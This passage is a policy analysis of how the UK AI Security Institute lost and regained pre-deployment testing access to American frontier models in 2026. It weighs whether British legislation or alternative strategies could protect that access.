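At the time AISI was ahead of the American institute. It had already begun testing unreleased models, while the American institute did not sign its agreements for pre-deployment access with OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024. TIME reported that AISI also had about ten times the American institute's budget, but suggested that the Americans might be better placed to take the lead if they secured exclusive access.

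In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and a spokesperson said the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The leading American companies could now get government testing in the United States.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to submit models voluntarily for testing 30 days before general release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says lobbying had reportedly cut the notice period from 90 days. The order gives the American government an exclusive preview, before any other "trusted partner". It applies to models above a classified threshold, and RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* complains that nobody outside can therefore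 see the criteria.

Ten days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the directive on 30 June, after 18 days.

The wording that RUSI quotes makes no exception for allied governments. Chatham House warned that restricting foreign safety institutes would weaken the evidence and trust governments need in a shared crisis. One critic in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) called export control "very poorly suited" to the purpose because it shut out allies just when they were supposed to be using the models for cyber-defence. AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own cyber tests by late July, so any interruption to its work was fairly short.

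The administration also intervened in launches without formal orders. In June the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before its launch. Constantin (2026) wrote in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

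### September and October 2026, day by day

- **1 September.** Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved American organisations, and Fable 5.1 alongside it. AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 for testing.
- **3 September.** OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested beforehand.
- **9 September.** Other outlets picked up a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI, including Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.
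- **10 September.** ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. It did not have Mythos 5.1 either, The Next Web reported.
- **22 September.** Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Trump and Burnham met at the United Nations in New York the same day.
- **24 September.** Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them.
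- **25 September.** A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.
- **9 October.** Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.
- **11 October.** The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and that companies could again give AISI early access.

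The often-quoted figure of 17 days is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Officials made the request before the first of those reports, on a date that isn't public.

### Which models did AISI miss?

*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) names Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna among the affected models. Neither company had confirmed this to Kelly by publication. All three models went on sale two days before Politico's story, so if the request covered them, officials must have made it before 22 September.

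From that day AISI could test the public versions like any other customer, but it had lost the chance to report a fault before launch. The reversal came in October, nearly three weeks after the launch.

Losing Mythos 5.1 was worse in one respect, because AISI could not buy access to it. The model has relaxed safeguards and is meant for cybersecurity and life sciences work. Anthropic wrote that only "a set of US organisations" could use it, and that the company was coordinating with the American government to admit more partners in the US and abroad.

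It is less certain that Anthropic withheld this model because of the same request. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) states that the White House's instruction in September prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic released the model on 1 September, so it must have decided who would test it in August or earlier. Politico was more careful, citing Mythos 5.1 as a sign that Anthropic appeared to have gone along with the request so far.

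OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra to AISI before the model's launch on 3 September, which it should not have been able to do if the White House was already keeping every new model from AISI. Perhaps American testers had finished with Astra early enough for AISI to test it too. Or the administration may have applied stricter rules to the Mythos models than to Astra, after its dispute with Anthropic over them in June.

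Some kind of American pressure is still the most likely explanation. Anthropic had given AISI earlier Mythos models, and it said in its announcement that it was working out wider access with the American government. But the company has not explained its decision, and it could have left AISI out on its own initiative to avoid another argument with the administration.

Anthropic had reportedly left AISI out before, with Claude 3 in 2024, although several reports called the 2026 exclusion the first. The 2026 case differed because AISI lost access after the two sides had worked together for about two years.

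### The American justification

A senior administration official told Politico that the White House wanted to review the models first because "they're American companies" and that this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". The aim was to make sure American systems were secure before the models were shared with partners, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

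The US government could have a sensible reason to delay access. If a new model can find unknown weaknesses in software that American hospitals and power companies use, the government would want to find them first and have time to repair them. Each additional organisation that can use the model before the repairs are finished adds some risk that the findings will leak.

But this argument applies poorly to AISI. A few dozen government testers working under secrecy rules pose far less danger to an American power company than the public does. The administration let Anthropic and OpenAI sell three of the models to the public on 22 September. If American systems were secure enough for that, it is hard to see why they weren't secure enough for AISI to have access a week earlier.

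Theft is a slightly better reason, since a hostile state might target AISI to steal an unreleased model. However, AISI normally uses models on the companies' own machines, so a thief who broke into AISI would not find the weights there. Irving told the Guardian in October, as Butcher reported, that the companies themselves "do not have security that would prevent an adversarial country from stealing the models". If he is right, the administration had more reason to worry about theft from the companies than from AISI.

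The official's claim that this was the policy for "every" new model is hard to check. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that organisations from the American left and right jointly asked for its release.

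Some commentators saw broader motives, which the official quoted by Politico did not mention. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In that case, a British-led network of safety institutes seeking early access to American models might look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. The lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech.

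### The British response and the reversal

Semafor reported that British officials feared the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier AI. Their public comments were mild. After the news about Mythos 5.1, a Cabinet Office spokesperson pointed out that AISI had just tested Astra and said that the risks "do not stop at national borders". AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

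Most of the effort seems to have taken place in private. Butcher relays a Telegraph account that the administration restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after Narayan lobbied for it. If so, the request had reached Google too, although the September reports named only Anthropic and OpenAI.

Lobbying may not be the whole explanation. The task force demanded incident reports two days before the reversal became public, which suggests that the administration was becoming more interested in safety anyway. The Straits Times reported that the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to questions about the change.

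Later events support the Telegraph's story. AISI tested Anthropic's next Mythos model, 5.2, before its release, although McBride had called the loss of Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come".

After the reversal, companies could share their models with AISI without annoying the White House, but they were still free not to. The administration could also make the same request again before any future launch.

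### Labour's promise of binding rules

Before the 2024 election Labour promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". By that September the new government was drafting a bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) cited press reports that the bill would make the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. Kyle assured executives at Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta that it would focus on large language models like ChatGPT, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*.

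The bill might not have done much for access even if Parliament had passed it quickly. Even the most detailed commitments, those made in Seoul, gave AISI no right of access to an American company's models, so making them binding as written would not have created one. Ministers would have had to write a new duty to guarantee access.

The bill had not reached Parliament by January 2025, and in August 2026 Narayan was still defending the voluntary system. He told Sandle, as proof that it worked, that AISI had pre-deployment access to almost every frontier model from Western companies, which no other country except the United States could match. He preferred to focus on outcomes rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". AISI lost that pre-deployment access within a month.

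The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill is a backbench proposal that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced with the campaign group ControlAI, which drafted the text. As Jones describes it, the bill would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor and restrict possible precursors. The ban would not give AISI access to models built in California.

### What a legal duty could achieve

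Suppose Parliament barred companies from offering a new frontier model to the British public until AISI had had access to it for 30 days. Under such a law, Google could not have released Gemini 2.5 Pro in Britain in March 2025 and let AISI test it afterwards. Every company would face the same wait, so cooperating would no longer put a company at a disadvantage. TIME suggested that a law might also give AISI more power by reducing its need to stay on good terms with the companies.

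The European Union already has powers of this sort. According to RUSI, the AI Act lets the EU's AI Office demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and appoint independent experts to do so. So far these powers have not put the EU ahead of Britain. The EU got access to Mythos in early June 2026 after weeks of negotiation, then lost it within days because of the American directive. The comparison is imperfect because ENISA is a separate body from the AI Office and the talks began before the Act took full effect in August, but it suggests that legal powers do not quickly secure access to a model.

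A legal duty might also make companies more guarded. According to RUSI, they are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily shown AISI how their safeguards work, in detail that would be hard to specify in a statute. Under a legal duty, their lawyers might advise them to provide only what the law lists.

The Tony Blair Institute tried to avoid this problem in its 2024 paper, which drew on discussions with industry, academics and civil society. It proposed making AISI independent in law but giving it no regulatory powers, so that companies would still trust it as a technical body. Ministers or a separate regulator could hold any power to compel companies. The Institute also advised leaving details such as model access to expert bodies rather than fixing them in an Act of Parliament, because the technology changes too fast.

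This division would help, but probably less than AISI hoped. A company that knew a regulator might read AISI's report would treat AISI's testers with some of the caution it showed the regulator. Parliament could limit what AISI passes on, though a strict limit would stop the regulator from acting on the most worrying findings.

### Could Britain enforce it?

British law can regulate what a company sells in Britain and what its staff do there, but it has very little power over a model that stays on servers in the United States. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so there was no British launch for Parliament to delay, and the 30-day rule would not have given AISI access to the model. Developers may increasingly release the most dangerous models this way, since both they and the American government like to start with a small group of trusted users.

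For models on general sale, a company might comply by launching in Britain a month late. British businesses would wait while their foreign competitors used the new model. The delay would only partly protect the public. It would stop a novice in Leeds from asking the model for help with a virus, but a hacker abroad could use it against a British hospital from the first day. The rule would still give AISI a month to warn the hospital if the company gave it the model before launching anywhere.

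The disadvantage would be much smaller if AISI ran its tests during the 30 days that American testers already have, because the company could then launch in both countries on the same day. This depends on the US government's consent, which Britain could not count on in September.

Ministers also worry about investment. eWeek described the view that stricter rules slow product launches and may drive investors away. A month's wait for a few models a year seems unlikely to decide where a company builds a data centre, but a government seeking investment from such companies may not want to take the risk.

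### What if Washington says no?

A British legal duty to give testers access could leave a company unable to obey both British and American law. Under the June directive, Anthropic would have broken American law by showing Mythos 5 to a British tester. Faced with such a duty, Anthropic would surely have obeyed the American government and, if necessary, withdrawn the model from Britain.

The September request was different because it was only a request. OpenAI could have replied that it had to give GPT-6 Sol to AISI or give up its British launch. A company that wants to cooperate might welcome that excuse. RUSI similarly thinks shared international standards would give companies more political strength to resist pressure from one government. But the White House could then replace its request with an order. Companies would have to take that risk seriously because it had issued an order in June.

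A British law would also deepen an existing disagreement with the United States. Burnham has promised to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue common safety standards, while Trump has argued that American developers should largely regulate themselves, according to Butcher. The Tony Blair Institute supported legislation in 2024, but wanted Britain to stay as consistent as possible with American and European rules.

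An agreement with Washington would deal with the American obstacle more directly. Chatham House reported that the G7 countries discussed a scheme at their June summit to give "trusted partners" access to the most advanced AI. A useful version for Britain would let AISI test a model at the same time as CAISI. But the April 2024 agreement already included shared access to models and did not prevent the September 2026 request, so Britain would need firmer terms.

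On balance, a narrow duty looks worth having for models that companies launch in Britain. It would prevent a repeat of the Gemini 2.5 Pro case and make it harder for a company to end AISI's access for convenience. It would not protect that access if the American government ordered a company to withhold it, and ministers would be unwise to claim that it would.

### Relying less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead concluded from the 17 days that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted and should become useful in ways that do not depend on that access. McBride called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

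Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI support British companies that test AI for customers. Several other national institutes already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, and it could become the industry standard. AISI could also help define the tests that an AI system must pass before, say, a power company uses it. The national accreditation body would then certify firms to carry out those tests. Ministers would have to widen AISI's remit to allow this work.

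They also want AISI to concentrate on a few neglected research problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions, and how to verify that a developer or a country is keeping to an agreement about AI. Britain has an advantage in verification because AISI belongs to neither of the AI superpowers, and both might accept it as a neutral expert.

RUSI offers some support for putting less emphasis on pre-release access. It warns against treating such access as inherently better, because tests at that stage show little about what a model adds to a real operation. That also depends on the attacker's skill and tools, which AISI can study using models that anyone can buy or download.

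None of this would tell officials what an unreleased model can do. They would have to wait for the public launch of closed models, and might wait much longer for a restricted model like Mythos 5.1. Cavanaugh and Camilleri accept that shifting away from early testing would free staff for other work, but those staff understand the newest models best, partly because they get to test them.

The proposals could still make early access more secure. If companies everywhere used AISI's software and followed its research, they would lose more by excluding AISI. It would also have valuable work to do during the next interruption in access, and British negotiators could worry a little less about annoying the companies or the White House.
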